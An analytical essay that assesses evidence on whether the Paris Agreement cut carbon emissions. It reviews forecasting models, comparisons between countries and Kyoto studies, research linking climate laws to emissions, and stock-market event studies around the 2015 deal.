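Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2025), in *Mitigation efforts to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and meet the Paris Agreement*, compare what happened up to 2024 with a statistical forecast built only on data from 1960 to 2015. That forecast is a better baseline than the average of some earlier period.

Their model forecasts each part of the identity separately for 157 countries. It takes population from the UN's projections, and for output per person it treats the United States as the frontier, growing at an uncertain rate, with other countries catching up at different speeds. For carbon intensity, it assumes each country follows a long-term trend with temporary departures. *Did the Paris Climate Agreement work?*, an explainer from Britain's Royal Statistical Society, says the model is "hierarchical" because it links the countries' trends, so that estimates for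 a country with poor data draw on patterns elsewhere. The model is "Bayesian" because it starts from a range of plausible values for each trend and narrows the range as data come in. The researchers then simulate 1,000 possible futures, multiply the three factors in each, and take the median and spread of the results.

| Change from 2015 to 2024 | First-round NDCs | Median forecast | What happened |
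|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions | −7% | +5.3% | +5.6% |
| Carbon intensity | −31% | −20% | −25% |
| Carbon intensity, per year | −4.1% | −2.4% | −3.1% |

Emissions followed the old trends almost exactly and were far from what governments had pledged. Carbon intensity fell faster than forecast, by 3.1% a year compared with a forecast of 2.4% and an average of 1.1% since 1960. Jiang and colleagues explain the two results by economic growth. By their figures, world output rose by 41%, or 3.9% a year, which more than offset the fall in intensity.

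The model then converts emissions into warming, using the IPCC's estimate that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C. Adding the data from 2016 to 2024 lowers the median warming projected for 2100 only from 2.6°C to 2.4°C, but narrows the 90% range from 1.6–3.9°C to 1.7–3.2°C. The chance of exceeding 3°C falls from 26% to 9%. The chance of staying below 2°C hardly changes, from 18% to 17%.

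The median barely moved even though the model now projects that annual emissions will fall by 64% by 2100, rather than by 10%. Most of that fall comes late in the century, when it does little to reduce total emissions over the century. Meeting pledges would lower the median somewhat more. If every country met its first-round NDC and kept cutting at the same rate afterwards, the median would be 2.1°C, with a 34% chance of staying below 2°C. With the second-round NDCs, the median would be 2.0°C and the chance 53%.

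The university's press release mistakenly overstates progress. It reports that the chance of staying below 2°C rose from 5% to 17%, but the 5% comes from an older study with a different estimate of how the climate responds. The paper used the same method for both dates and found no improvement.

The authors' claims about causes also vary. In the press release, Raftery calls it good news that the Agreement "did work in reducing at least carbon intensity". In *Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?*, a blog post about the paper, he writes that the data fit such an effect but don't prove it. The blog post's more cautious claim is right, because the model's 90% range for the fall in intensity was 8% to 27%, so even a fall of 25% was within the range projected from earlier trends.

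### Pielke's before-and-after test

Pielke (2024), in *We'll Always Have Paris*, compared how fast carbon intensity fell in the eight years before and the eight years after Paris, for the world and for the 20 biggest emitters. The global rate of decline was about 2% a year in both periods. In *Energy Transition*, he repeated the comparison with ten-year periods and found rates of 1.9% before and 2.1% after.

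He also calculated that cutting emissions by 80% by 2050 would require the world to reduce them by about 5.8% a year. If output grows by 2.5% a year at the same time, intensity has to fall by 8.1% a year, which is four times the actual rate and far faster than any of the 20 countries achieved.

However, 14 of the 20 cut their intensity faster after Paris, but they produced 39.2% of global emissions in 2023, while the six that slowed down produced 41.4%. China was the most important of the six. According to CSIRO's summary, 40 countries significantly cut their fossil emissions while their economies grew in 2016–2025, up from 22 in the previous decade. This pattern could result from a treaty that changed policy in many medium-sized countries but not in China, or from cheaper solar panels and wind turbines.

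Another flaw in the global average is that it depends on where growth happens. Jiang and colleagues found that China emits more than three times as much carbon dioxide per unit of output as Germany. In a world of two countries with intensities of 1 and 3, average intensity rises by 11% if the dirtier country's share of output grows from a quarter to a third, even though neither country's intensity has changed. Correcting for this would probably not help the case for Paris. China was gaining share faster before 2015, so the improvement within countries in those years was likely greater than 1.9%.

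The decline in intensity is older than climate policy, but Pielke goes too far when he concludes from this that "global climate policy does not drive decarbonization." A steady trend can have changing causes. Efficiency standards and subsidies may have replaced the easy efficiency gains of the 1970s and 1980s as those ran out. He also compares two decades that both had climate policy, since the EU, for example, launched its carbon market in 2005. His comparison therefore seems a fair test of whether Paris added something to existing efforts, but it can't show whether those efforts worked.

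### Redoing the sum

One research team found that carbon intensity fell almost three times as fast after Paris, while Pielke found that the rate of decline hardly changed. They used different comparison periods, but their figures for the years after Paris also differ, at 3.1% and 2.1% a year. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels is fairly easy to count, so the emissions data are unlikely to explain this gap. The data on economic output are a more likely cause.

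Jiang and colleagues calculate that emissions per unit of output (intensity) fell by 25%. Emissions rose by 5.6% and output by 41%, and 1.056 / 1.41 = 0.75.

But 41% is a lot of growth for nine years that included a pandemic. Knoema's *Gross domestic product per capita based on purchasing-power-parity in constant prices*, a table on a statistics website, shows output per person rising from 17,677 dollars in 2015 to 20,610 in 2023, a factor of 1.166. These figures are adjusted for inflation and for differences in living costs between countries. Population grew by about 1% a year, or a factor of 1.083 over eight years. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 1.26 for total output. If 2024 was like 2023, with growth of a little over 3%, the factor for all nine years is about 1.30.

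Output rose 30%, so intensity fell to 1.056 / 1.30 = 0.81 times its starting level. That is a drop of 19%, or 2.3% a year, slightly slower than the forecast of 2.4%.

The extra growth could have come from the way Jiang and colleagues joined two series of output per person. Up to 2022 they used the Maddison Project, a historical database that is adjusted for inflation, as Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) confirms. For 2023 and 2024 they used the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook*, and multiplied each country's figures by the ratio between the two series in 2022. This makes the levels match in 2022 but leaves the IMF series' growth rates after that date unchanged. The IMF publishes output per person both with and without an adjustment for inflation, and the paper doesn't specify which version the team used.

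If they used the unadjusted version, two years of inflation would count as economic growth. The dollars in these series follow American prices, which rose by about 6% from 2022 to 2024. That would explain most of the gap between 1.30 and 1.41, which is about 8%.

The paper's results for the United States fit the same explanation. Emissions there fell by 10% and carbon intensity by 32%, which implies that output grew by about 32% (0.90 / 0.68 = 1.32). The American national accounts show growth of about 24% after inflation, and the difference is again close to two years' inflation. This evidence is circumstantial, and the gap could have another cause. The team has published its data and code, so others can test the explanation.

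The table below shows how much the apparent break depends on these choices. The rates are annual falls in carbon intensity.

| Output figures | Compared with | Before | After | Speed-up (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, up 41% | Average since 1960 | 1.1% | 3.1% | 2.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues, up 41% | Forecast from data to 2015 | 2.4% | 3.1% | 0.7 |
| Up 30% | Average since 1960 | 1.1% | 2.3% | 1.2 |
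| Up 30% | Forecast from data to 2015 | 2.4% | 2.3% | −0.1 |
| World Bank, used by Pielke | 2005–2015 | 1.9% | 2.1% | 0.2 |

Replacing the average since 1960 with the forecast removes 1.3 points of the speed-up, and replacing the output figures removes another 0.8, leaving no speed-up. The forecast is the better comparison because it used only data from before Paris and already showed intensity falling more than twice as fast as the average since 1960.

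The rows with 30% growth also have a weakness, because they compare new output figures with a forecast based on the Maddison series. Pielke's row avoids this by using World Bank output throughout, with IMF growth estimates for 2025. It shows only a slight acceleration.

Lower growth would also undercut the paper's main explanation, that an economic boom offset the progress on carbon intensity. The median forecasts of 5.3% more emissions and 20% less intensity together imply output growth of about 32%. If output actually grew by 30%, there was no unexpected boom, and emissions, output and carbon intensity would all have roughly matched what the old trends predicted.

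The warming results may need correcting as well. Jiang and colleagues attribute the steeper projected fall in emissions to the faster decline in intensity, and that decline would be slower after the correction. But the model would probably also project less economic growth, which would lower emissions. Without rerunning the model, it's hard to know whether the 0.2°C improvement would get bigger or smaller.

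Paris could have had an effect too small to see in global data. The forecast range of 8% to 27% over nine years means that intensity could have fallen by 0.9% to 3.4% a year without looking unusual. If the Agreement sped up the decline by half a percentage point a year, emissions after ten years would be about 5% lower than without it. That is nearly 2 billion tonnes a year, or twice what Japan emits. Neither test could reliably detect a change of that size, even though it would be a major achievement for a treaty without penalties.

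## Comparing countries when almost all of them joined

A speed-up of half a percentage point a year is too small to stand out in global emissions, but it might show up in a comparison between countries, because recessions and oil shocks hit many countries at once and so partly cancel out. However, it is hard to find countries unaffected by the Paris Agreement, since almost all of them joined.

The economists de Silva and Tenreyro (2021), in *Climate-Change Pledges, Actions and Outcomes*, tried comparing countries that signed the Agreement with countries that did not. Of the 186 countries in their data, 176 had signed, so ten countries had to represent the world without Paris. To make the groups more alike, they gave extra weight to signatories that resembled the non-signatories in income, population, urbanisation and past emissions. They found no effect, but their data end in 2018, and they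 accept that two years may be too short. (De Silva and Tenreyro reissued the paper in 2026 with the same abstract, so the newer date is no sign of newer evidence.)

### What to compare instead

Researchers can compare countries that ratified early with countries that ratified late, using the late ones as a comparison group until they ratify. Like any difference-in-differences estimate, the result can be biased by earlier trends, spillovers between countries and action taken before ratification. Isaksen (2018) argues that earlier studies of air pollution treaties did not handle these problems adequately. The method also assumes that a government starts trying to meet the agreement's goals when it ratifies.

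Ratification date is an especially poor measure of a country's effort under the Paris Agreement. According to the Dutch government's treaty database, Albania, Antigua and Barbuda and Argentina all ratified on 21 September 2016. Afghanistan, Andorra and Armenia followed in February and March 2017, and Angola in November 2020. This order probably reflects how each country handles treaties more than its climate policy. Governments had also filed their first NDCs by 2016, so a late ratifier usually had a climate target in the years before it ratified, when it is counted as unaffected by the agreement.

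Comparing countries by the strength of their targets is more informative. De Silva and Tenreyro found that countries with numerical targets had emissions about 10% lower than those that merely signed. The difference comes mainly from the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, under which over 40% of signatories set no numerical target. But this comparison assumes that emissions in countries with strong and weak targets would otherwise have followed similar paths. Governments often promise roughly what they expect to happen anyway, so a country may have set a strong target because it already expected its emissions to fall.

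A synthetic control is a weighted blend of unaffected countries that stands in for the country under study. Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, used this method on the Kyoto Protocol. They first chose weights, adding up to 100%, that made the blend match the real country's emissions and economy as closely as possible before the treaty. They then followed the blend forward and calculated, for each year:

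effect = actual emissions − emissions of the blend

A negative gap means the country emitted less than expected. Finally, they repeated the procedure for countries without a treaty target. If these placebo countries have equally large gaps, the original gap is probably noise.

This method assumes that a blend of countries that matched a country's emissions in the past would have kept matching them, though it doesn't need the countries to be on parallel paths. For Great Britain, the best blend of countries without Kyoto targets was 55% Singapore, 17% Macao, 13% Albania, 13% United States and 2% Gabon. It isn't obvious why that blend should predict well what Britain would have emitted after 2002. For Paris, there are hardly any countries to blend, because nearly every candidate joined too.

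All of these comparisons also miss any effect that countries share. If Paris had led every government to cut emissions by 5%, early and late ratifiers would look the same and the estimated effect would be zero. Almer and Winkler point out that measuring a treaty's total effect would take "a twin Earth" without the treaty. This is a particular problem for the temperature goal because every country got the same 1.5°C goal on the same day, whereas NDCs and ratification dates differ between countries.

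### The direct attempts on Paris

*The Effect of the Paris Agreement on Carbon Emissions* (Paulin, 2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, compares countries that had ratified the agreement with those that had not yet done so. Paulin found a small overall fall in emissions, which came only from countries that ratified in 2017, and found that emissions fell in developing countries but not in developed ones.

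It would be odd for ratification to work for countries that ratified in 2017 but not for those that ratified in 2016, which had longer to act. When a researcher splits a small effect by year and then by wealth, one of the groups may well show a fall by chance. The control group also shrinks with each ratification, until only a few countries are left. The thesis is a sensible first attempt, but its result is at most weak evidence of an effect.

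In *Has the Paris Agreement Shaped Emission Trends?* (2025), Al Mamun, Ehsanullah and colleagues studied 106 middle-income countries from 1980 onwards. Their model relates emissions per person to energy use, income and population, and adds a variable that is 0 before 2015 and 1 from then on. The coefficient on this variable was 0.96 and not statistically significant, so they concluded that Paris had not changed emissions.

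That conclusion doesn't follow. Without a comparison group, the variable can't separate the treaty's effect from the effects of other changes around 2015. The model also holds energy use constant, which removes part of the treaty's effect, because using less energy is one of the main ways a country could respond.

Some of the other results look wrong too. Al Mamun and colleagues report that in the long run, emissions fall when energy use or population rises, which they attribute to cleaner energy and urbanisation. I suspect they just read the signs backwards. Statistical software usually prints this kind of equation with every term on one side, so the signs flip when the terms move to the other. If that is what happened, the Paris coefficient may have the wrong sign as well, though it would still be insignificant.

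*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, a political science conference paper, is a better-designed attempt that uses a more general form of synthetic control. After adjusting for past trends and for which countries were likely to take part, its author found no detectable effect of Kyoto or Paris. Using the same method, the author found a sharp fall in hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, among countries that joined the Kigali Amendment of 2016. The author argues that Kigali worked because members can withhold benefits from a country that cheats, whereas under Paris they can only retaliate by abandoning their own emissions cuts, which hurts everyone.

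The Kigali result shows that the method can detect a large effect. But a steep drop in a few industrial gases is much easier to detect than a fall of a few per cent in all greenhouse gases, so the method could still have missed a modest effect of Paris. Peer-reviewed research doesn't seem to have produced a better comparison yet. The forecast by Jiang and colleagues, for instance, compares each country with its own past rather than with other countries.

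### Kyoto as the easier case

The Kyoto Protocol is easier to study than the Paris Agreement because only 37 industrialised countries took on binding targets. They agreed to cut emissions to an average of 5.2% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States never ratified, which leaves at least one large, rich country for comparison. Researchers still disagree about whether the treaty worked.

Almer and Winkler report that studies by the economists Aichele and Felbermayr (2012, 2013) and by another team (2015) found that binding targets cut emissions by 7–10%. According to Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*, Maamoun's *The Kyoto protocol* (2019) compared industrialised countries with a synthetic "No-Kyoto" scenario and found a reduction of about 7%.

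| Study | Comparison | Emissions of countries with targets |
|---|---|---|
| De Silva and Tenreyro | Signatories and non-signatories | 34% lower |
| Aichele and Felbermayr | Countries with and without binding targets | 7–10% lower |
| Maamoun | Industrialised countries and a synthetic control | About 7% lower |
| Almer and Winkler | 15 countries, each with its own synthetic control | No lasting fall |

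Much of the disagreement comes from trends that began before the treaty. Almer and Winkler show that before 1997, emissions were fairly flat in industrialised countries but already rising in others, so the two groups lacked the parallel trends that difference-in-differences requires. De Silva and Tenreyro explain their 34% estimate by a similar divergence. Emissions rose steeply in countries that did not sign, and they argue that Kyoto stopped signatories from following. They adjust for income and population, but it is still hard to believe that rich countries' emissions would have been that much higher without Kyoto. They also found that signatories' emissions were already lower in the year before the agreement. They attribute this to early action after the 1997 deal, but it could equally reflect an older trend.

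Eastern Europe also complicates the comparison. Its economies collapsed after 1989, and emissions fell with them. By 2000, the gap between Poland and its synthetic control equalled 42–63% of Poland's 1989 emissions, depending on the control group, for reasons unrelated to Kyoto. Many countries in the region then received targets so loose that they had no reason to cut emissions. Almer and Winkler excluded these countries, and suspect that other studies found effects of 7–10% partly because they included them.

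These are good reasons to doubt the larger estimates. But Almer and Winkler's result is weaker evidence against Kyoto than it looks, because their synthetic controls are not precise enough. Before ratification, the controls missed the typical country's actual emissions by about 9% when built from other countries and about 7% when built from US states. Those errors are roughly as large as the effect they were looking for. With US states, the best match for Portugal was Nevada alone. Some of the gaps after ratification were also implausibly large. By 2010, British emissions exceeded those of Britain's synthetic control, in which Singapore had the largest weight, by about half of what Britain had emitted when it ratified, and nobody attributes that gap to Kyoto.

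Almer and Winkler got much the same answer when they reran the analysis without Nevada and Delaware, but their results have changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version, *The Effect of Kyoto Emission Targets on Domestic CO2 Emissions*, covered seven countries and found a clear effect only in Great Britain. In the 2015 paper, Great Britain is no longer an exception.

Maamoun assessed the industrialised countries as a group, which should make a 7% effect easier to detect because errors for single countries partly average out. The average can still be wrong if the whole group was changing for some other reason. In Climate Foresight's *Success or failure?*, Winkler accepts that the countries met their combined target but says they did so "more by coincidence" than because of the treaty.

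I think Kyoto cut its members' emissions by between 0 and 7%. Two decades of research haven't narrowed that range further, even though Kyoto had a real comparison group, so country comparisons are unlikely to settle the effect of Paris.

### From treaty to law to emissions

Another approach is to break the question in two. Did Paris lead governments to pass climate laws, and did those laws cut emissions?

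The evidence on whether the laws worked is better. Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, examined about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. They first looked for sudden drops in emissions from each country's buildings, electricity, industry and transport, relative to other countries, and then checked which policies the government had introduced around that time. They found 69 large drops, averaging 19.4%, and could match 63 of them to at least one policy.

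A match on its own proves little, because many would occur by chance. The 1,500 policies are spread over 41 countries and four sectors, or about nine per sector in each country over 25 years. If governments had adopted them at random times, a window of two years either side of any date would contain at least one policy about 84% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because some governments adopt far more policies than others, but the actual match rate was only 91%.

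The case for carbon pricing is stronger because separate lines of evidence agree. Stechemesser and colleagues found that taxes on carbon and fuel were associated with large drops in emissions even without other policies, while subsidies and bans usually did better in combination. Bans in the buildings sector, for example, were associated with a drop of about 32% when combined with other policies and about 13% alone. De Silva and Tenreyro estimate that a national carbon tax lowers emissions by about 19% and an emissions trading scheme by about 27%. Those figures may be too high, since the same method gave 34% for Kyoto, but some climate laws probably cut emissions a lot.

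None of this shows that countries passed the laws because of Paris. Suppose that laws passed since 2015 cut a country's emissions by 10%, and that without Paris its parliament would have passed laws that cut them by 8%. Then Paris is responsible for 2 percentage points of the cut. Stechemesser and colleagues estimate only the total effect of the laws, which is the 10% in this example. Their method controls for international policies but doesn't estimate their effect.

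De Silva and Tenreyro's counts give some idea of how many laws would have been passed anyway. The counts separate laws, which parliaments pass, from policies, which governments adopt on their own authority.

| | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| New climate laws | 78 | 272 | 394 |
| New climate policies | 31 | 276 | 724 |
| Countries with at least one law by the end of the decade | 62 | 119 | 156 |

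The number of new laws more than tripled in the 2000s and grew by 45% in the 2010s, so the growth in legislation began well before Paris. The number of policies kept growing faster, but more than half of the 2010s had passed before the Agreement. The database also leaves out measures that governments have since repealed, so it probably undercounts those from the early decades. In Stechemesser and colleagues' data, the number of policies rises steadily from 1998. The strongest evidence of a change after Paris is still the rise in framework laws from 19 to 45, but these laws could also be the next stage of the same trend.

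Paris might instead have made existing kinds of policy work better. *Do Climate Policies Deliver?* (Pérez González and Vargas Giagnocavo, 2025), written for the Spanish bank BBVA, tested this on 50 economies from 1990 to 2023. When a government tightened economy-wide climate policy by one standard deviation, emissions per unit of output were almost 5% lower six years later. After 2015 the fall was faster and larger, at least for the first three years. But the model doesn't adjust for worldwide trends, apart from the shocks of 2008 and 2020. The same carbon tax would cut more emissions in 2019 than in 2009 simply because solar panels had become cheaper. The paper found no clear change after Paris for international policy, which includes joining treaties.

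Researchers can ask people or read documents to find out where laws came from. In an OECD survey, fewer than half of respondents thought that climate policies would be stringent without Paris, but they could only guess what would have happened. Drafts, impact assessments and parliamentary debates can show when work on a law began and where its target came from.

Sometimes the dates of a country's policies are enough to show that Paris can't fully explain a drop in its emissions. Stechemesser and colleagues found large drops in emissions from British power stations in 2015 and 2016, which could look like an effect of Paris in a before-and-after comparison. But Britain had introduced a minimum carbon price in 2013, alongside support for renewables and stricter air pollution rules. Emissions from Chinese industry dropped in 2016, three years after the government began launching pilot carbon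 markets. China also cut fossil fuel subsidies in 2016, so Paris could have played some part there, but it can't explain the carbon markets that came before it.

It is harder to show that Paris caused a law. A mention of the Agreement in the preamble is weak evidence because it is easy to add. A draft whose target became stricter after 2015, with internal documents in which officials give the temperature goal as the reason, would be much stronger evidence. A few such cases would show only that Paris can influence laws, since researchers tend to pick famous successes. To estimate how often it did, they would need to trace the history of a random sample of laws from before and after 2015, along with bills that failed.

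## Reading share prices around the agreement

Share prices should show the first reaction to a treaty, because they depend on the profits that investors expect from each company. Coal shares fell and solar shares rose on Monday 14 December 2015, the first trading day after the Paris Agreement, as they should have if investors thought the agreement would bring stricter climate policy. But most of the gain in clean-energy shares that researchers credit to Paris came after the US Congress reached a deal that week to extend tax credits for solar and wind power.

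### How an event study works

An event study compares share returns around a news event with the returns expected without it. The researcher chooses a window of days when the news could have moved prices. A short window can miss leaks and slow reactions, while a long one includes the effects of unrelated news.

Next, the researcher estimates the expected return. The usual method takes about 200 trading days from before the event and fits a line relating the share's daily return to the market's. The slope of the line, *b*, measures how strongly the share follows the market, and the intercept, *a*, is its average drift. The abnormal return is the part that general market movement does not explain:

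abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

Take an invented coal company with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.2, and a window of three days.

| | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | +1.0% | +1.2% | −0.8% | −2.0% |
| Day 1 | −0.5% | −0.6% | −1.6% | −1.0% |
| Day 2 | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.6% | 0.0% |
| Total | +1.0% | +1.2% | −1.8% | −3.0% |

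The share lost only 1.8%, but given the market it should have gained 1.2%, so its cumulative abnormal return is −3%.

The last step is to test whether −3% is unusual. If the share's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 points a day, it varies by about 2.6 points over three days, and a 3% loss could easily be chance. Researchers therefore average over many companies. If 25 companies moved independently, their average would typically vary by only about 0.5 points over three days, and an average loss of 3% would be very strong evidence against chance. But coal companies tend to move together. If the correlation between their abnormal returns is 0.5, the average varies by about 1.9 points, and the same loss could again be chance. Many striking results in this field weaken a lot after correcting for this correlation.

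The method also removes only the general movement of the market. If the oil price falls during the window for reasons unrelated to the agreement, oil shares fall with it, and the loss counts as abnormal.

### The week after Paris

Coal shares fell the most on 14 December, Kar-Gupta, Nielsen and Gopinath (2015) reported for Reuters in *Paris Climate Deal Sinks Coal Stocks, Lifts Renewable Energy*. Peabody Energy fell 11.3% and Consol Energy 4.9%. An index of US oil and gas shares slipped 0.5%, while a global solar index rose 1.9% and a clean-energy fund 1.4%. Several investors were unimpressed by the non-binding deal. One fund manager said that what would matter was "individual countries' policies, most of which are happening notwithstanding an international agreement."

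Peabody's fall is less dramatic than it looks, because the company was in deep financial trouble and was under bankruptcy protection by the following November. If a company's mines are worth 100 and it owes 90, its shares are worth 10. A 1% fall in the value of the mines then reduces the value of the shares by 10%.

Researchers have since studied larger samples. *Do financial markets respond to green opportunities?* (Kruse, Mohnen and Sato, 2024) found that US companies with a significant share of green revenue gained about 10% on average. Polluters reacted less, and only those in oil and gas extraction were affected. *Climate change events and stock market returns* (Antoniuk and Leirvik, 2021) used 118 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. *Stock Market Reactions to International Climate Negotiations* (Schütze, Aleksovski and Mozetič) compared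 companies with green revenue and large emitters around the world. The economist Samson Mukanjari used a longer window in his doctoral thesis, which the University of Gothenburg summarises in *Climate related political events can provide insights for policy makers*.

| Study | Window | Green shares | Polluters' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruse and colleagues | Five days after the deal | About +10% | Smaller effect, only in oil and gas extraction |
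| Antoniuk and Leirvik | One day before to five days after | +8.4% | −4.3% |
| Schütze and colleagues | 10 to 17 December | +0.4%, not significant | −1.4% |
| Mukanjari's thesis | 13 days, from the start of the talks | A gain | Coal −8%, natural gas −16% |

All four studies found that green shares did better than polluters' shares, but the size of the gap varies enormously, partly because the studies define green differently. A company needed only 10% green revenue to make Schütze and colleagues' list, while the funds in Antoniuk and Leirvik's sample specialise in clean energy. Other events that week probably explain the rest of the variation.

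On the night of Tuesday 15 December, leaders in the US Congress agreed to extend the 30% tax credit for solar power, which had been due to drop to 10% after 2016. Fox Business' *Why Solar Stocks Were On Fire Today* called it the industry's biggest win ever in Congress. Analysts quoted by the International Business Times expected the extension to add 54% to new US solar capacity over five years. The table compares the reaction to each piece of news. Wednesday's figures are prices during trading rather than at the close, and come from *More Solar* (2015), a blog post that reproduces reports from the financial magazine Barron's.

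| | Monday 14 December, after Paris | Wednesday 16 December, after the tax deal |
|---|---|---|
| First Solar | +0.9% | +8.4% |
| SunPower | −1% | +12% |
| Solar index (Monday) or solar fund (Wednesday) | +1.9% | +5.7% |

Antoniuk and Leirvik publish daily results, which show how much of the gain came before the tax deal. If their day 0 is Monday 14 December, clean-energy funds had abnormal returns of 1.5% on Monday and 0.9% on Tuesday, followed by 3.1% on Wednesday, 1.1% on Thursday and 1.8% on Friday, when Congress was due to vote on the bill (MIT Technology Review, *Congress Extends Tax Credits for Renewables*, 2015). The six-day gain from Monday is 8.7%, of which only 2.4 points came before the tax deal.

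Some investors may have taken several days to digest the Paris text, so 2.4% could be too low. It could also be too high, if some bought solar shares early in the week because they expected the tax deal. But a five-day window for US shares can't separate the effect of the agreement from that of the tax deal, which is a serious problem for any estimate of 8% or 10%. The global sample also gives reason for caution. By the dates that Schütze and colleagues give, their green companies fell by about 0.2% on the Monday, as did the polluters, and had their best day on the Wednesday.

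The clean-energy result is also less certain than Antoniuk and Leirvik suggest. They call it highly significant on every test, but the strictest test in their table gives a 16% probability of a result that large by chance. That test allows for funds that move together and for bigger price swings during the event. The fall in fossil-fuel funds also fails that test, with a probability of 40%.

Falling oil prices distort the results for polluters. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, ended a meeting on Friday 4 December 2015 without agreeing a limit on production, and oil prices fell sharply the following Monday. Mukanjari's 13-day window includes that meeting. When the Paris deal came, oil and gas were both trading at their lowest prices in more than seven years, so climate diplomacy is unlikely to explain most of a 16% fall in gas shares. Antoniuk and Leirvik found that fossil-fuel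 funds started falling five trading days before the event date of 14 December, and concluded that investors were anticipating bad news from Paris. But that was the Monday after the OPEC meeting, so the fall in oil prices seems a better explanation.

Excluding the effects of the tax deal and the oil price, specialised clean-energy shares gained perhaps 2% and large emitters lost around 1%, with coal losing more. The reaction was real but small for a deal that many people called historic.

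### Elections as a second test

The reaction may have been small because investors expected the deal. Mukanjari and Thomas Sterner therefore compared Paris with Donald Trump's election in November 2016, which surprised nearly everyone. Trump had promised to revive coal and leave the Agreement. *Do Markets Trump Politics?* (Mukanjari and Sterner 2017) found little effect on energy companies from either event, although the gap between renewable and coal shares did move. Mukanjari and Sterner (2018) again found "only moderate effects" on fossil-fuel companies. The published version (Mukanjari and Sterner 2024) added Joe Biden's election in 2020 and also covered renewable companies, which reacted most, gaining from Paris and Biden's win and losing from Trump's. Fossil-fuel companies largely moved the opposite way, but the effects were too small to raise fears of a financial collapse, according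 to a summary from IIIEE, Mukanjari's institute at Lund University.

Share price results for polluters depend heavily on where the companies operate. US coal shares rose about 11% on Trump's election, according to the University of Gothenburg, and Peabody's rose 50%. But shares in the large emitters that Schütze and colleagues followed worldwide fell 0.65% over the next few days. Investors seem to have expected help for American coal mines but little change elsewhere.

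Elections avoid the problem of anticipation, but they change many policies at once. Aklin (2018), who studied renewable energy shares after Trump's win, thought investors were ultimately worried about trade barriers, since the White House has limited power over the industry in other ways. A fall in solar shares caused by tariffs would not be evidence about the effect of the Paris Agreement.

Trump's announcement on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Agreement is a cleaner test, because it was about Paris and little else. Schütze and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on the share prices of green companies or polluters. Investors may have expected the exit since the election, or given it little weight because it could not take effect before 2020. Or they may never have thought that membership had much effect on US policy. In the week of the Paris deal, a national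 tax credit moved First Solar's shares about nine times as much as the treaty did, which suggests the last explanation.

### Thirty years of climate conferences

Paris was one of the annual UN climate conferences, known as COPs. Lamboll, Al Khourdajie and Pelz (2025) studied the whole series since 1995 in *How stocks judge COPs*. They built four groups of up to 32 large companies: fossil-fuel producers, renewable energy companies, companies with good environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings and, for comparison, companies with middling ESG ratings. They compared returns during the conferences with returns at other times of the year.

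| | Effect per day during a COP | Effect per day during an OPEC meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Highly rated companies | +0.09% | No clear effect |
| Renewable energy companies | −0.06%, not significant | −0.12%, borderline |
| Fossil-fuel companies | −0.04%, not robust | +0.25% |

The gain for highly rated companies totals about 0.9% over ten trading days. It remained when the researchers changed the model, and in a separate test these companies did better during COPs than in any of the 22 comparison periods. The loss for fossil-fuel companies disappeared when the researchers fitted the model differently. Renewable companies showed no gain, although they stand to benefit most from climate policy.

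Lamboll and colleagues conclude that investors respond to COPs based on companies' ESG ratings rather than on which companies would profit from a shift away from fossil fuels. A company can earn a good rating without producing any clean energy. Plausibly, climate news makes people buy sustainable funds, which hold highly rated shares. If so, the rise in those shares reflects demand for investments labelled sustainable and is weak evidence of what policy investors expect.

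The comparison with OPEC shows the method can detect a meeting's effect on energy shares, but the method is less useful for judging how much COPs matter. If investors' expectations are right on average, good and bad surprises cancel out over thirty conferences, and the average effect is close to zero even if some conferences were very important. Price swings are a better test because surprises in either direction make them larger. Lamboll and colleagues found that fossil-fuel and renewable shares did not consistently swing more during COPs, beyond a general rise across the market. Both types of share swung more during OPEC meetings. This suggests most COPs have given energy investors little new information, though it doesn't rule out an exception in 2015.

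### A jump in price or a lasting change in returns

Investors can react to climate policy in two ways. They may change their forecast of a company's profits, or they may change the return they require for holding its shares. Transition risk, the risk that climate policy or cleaner technology reduces the value of a polluting company, could do both. (Banks could respond in a similar way, by charging polluters more or lending them less.)

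A change in required returns has a confusing effect on share prices. If a company pays out the same amount every year for ever, then

price = yearly payout / required return

Suppose a polluting company pays out 8 a year per share and investors require an 8% return, so the share costs 100. If investors come to see the company as riskier and require 9%, the price drops to 89. Existing shareholders lose 11% at once, but later buyers earn 9% a year instead of 8%. If investors come to accept 7.5% instead of 8% on a green share, its price jumps by about 7%, and later returns are half a point a year lower.

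In *Propensity score with factor loadings*, the latest study of European shares, Forino, Mercatanti and Morelli (2026) found that the Paris Agreement lowered the returns of green companies by 4 to 7% in the first quarter of 2016, depending on the method. They counted a company as green if it issued a green bond, which funds environmental projects, between 2016 and 2019. They attribute the lower returns to investors becoming willing to earn less in exchange for owning green shares.

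The arithmetic doesn't support this. A drop in the required return from 8% to 7.5% would lower returns by only about 0.1 percentage points a quarter, and it would first raise the price by roughly as much as these shares fell. The study could not have detected that rise, because it uses quarterly prices and its "after" period starts in the first quarter of 2016, so any change in the second half of December 2015 counts as "before" the deal.

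A more likely explanation is the heavy fall in European bank shares in early 2016, caused by worries about negative interest rates and bad loans. Financial companies make up 55% of the 29 green companies but only 14% of the comparison group. If financial shares did 17% worse than other shares that quarter, this difference in composition alone would produce a gap of 7%. Forino and colleagues give more weight to comparison companies with past returns similar to those of the green ones, which should remove some of this problem. In a further check, they also adjust for size, debt, profitability and ESG score, but not for sector. They found no effect when they pretended that the Agreement took place in 2011, 2013 or 2015, which supports the method in general but doesn't rule out distortion from a shock to banks that happened only in 2016.

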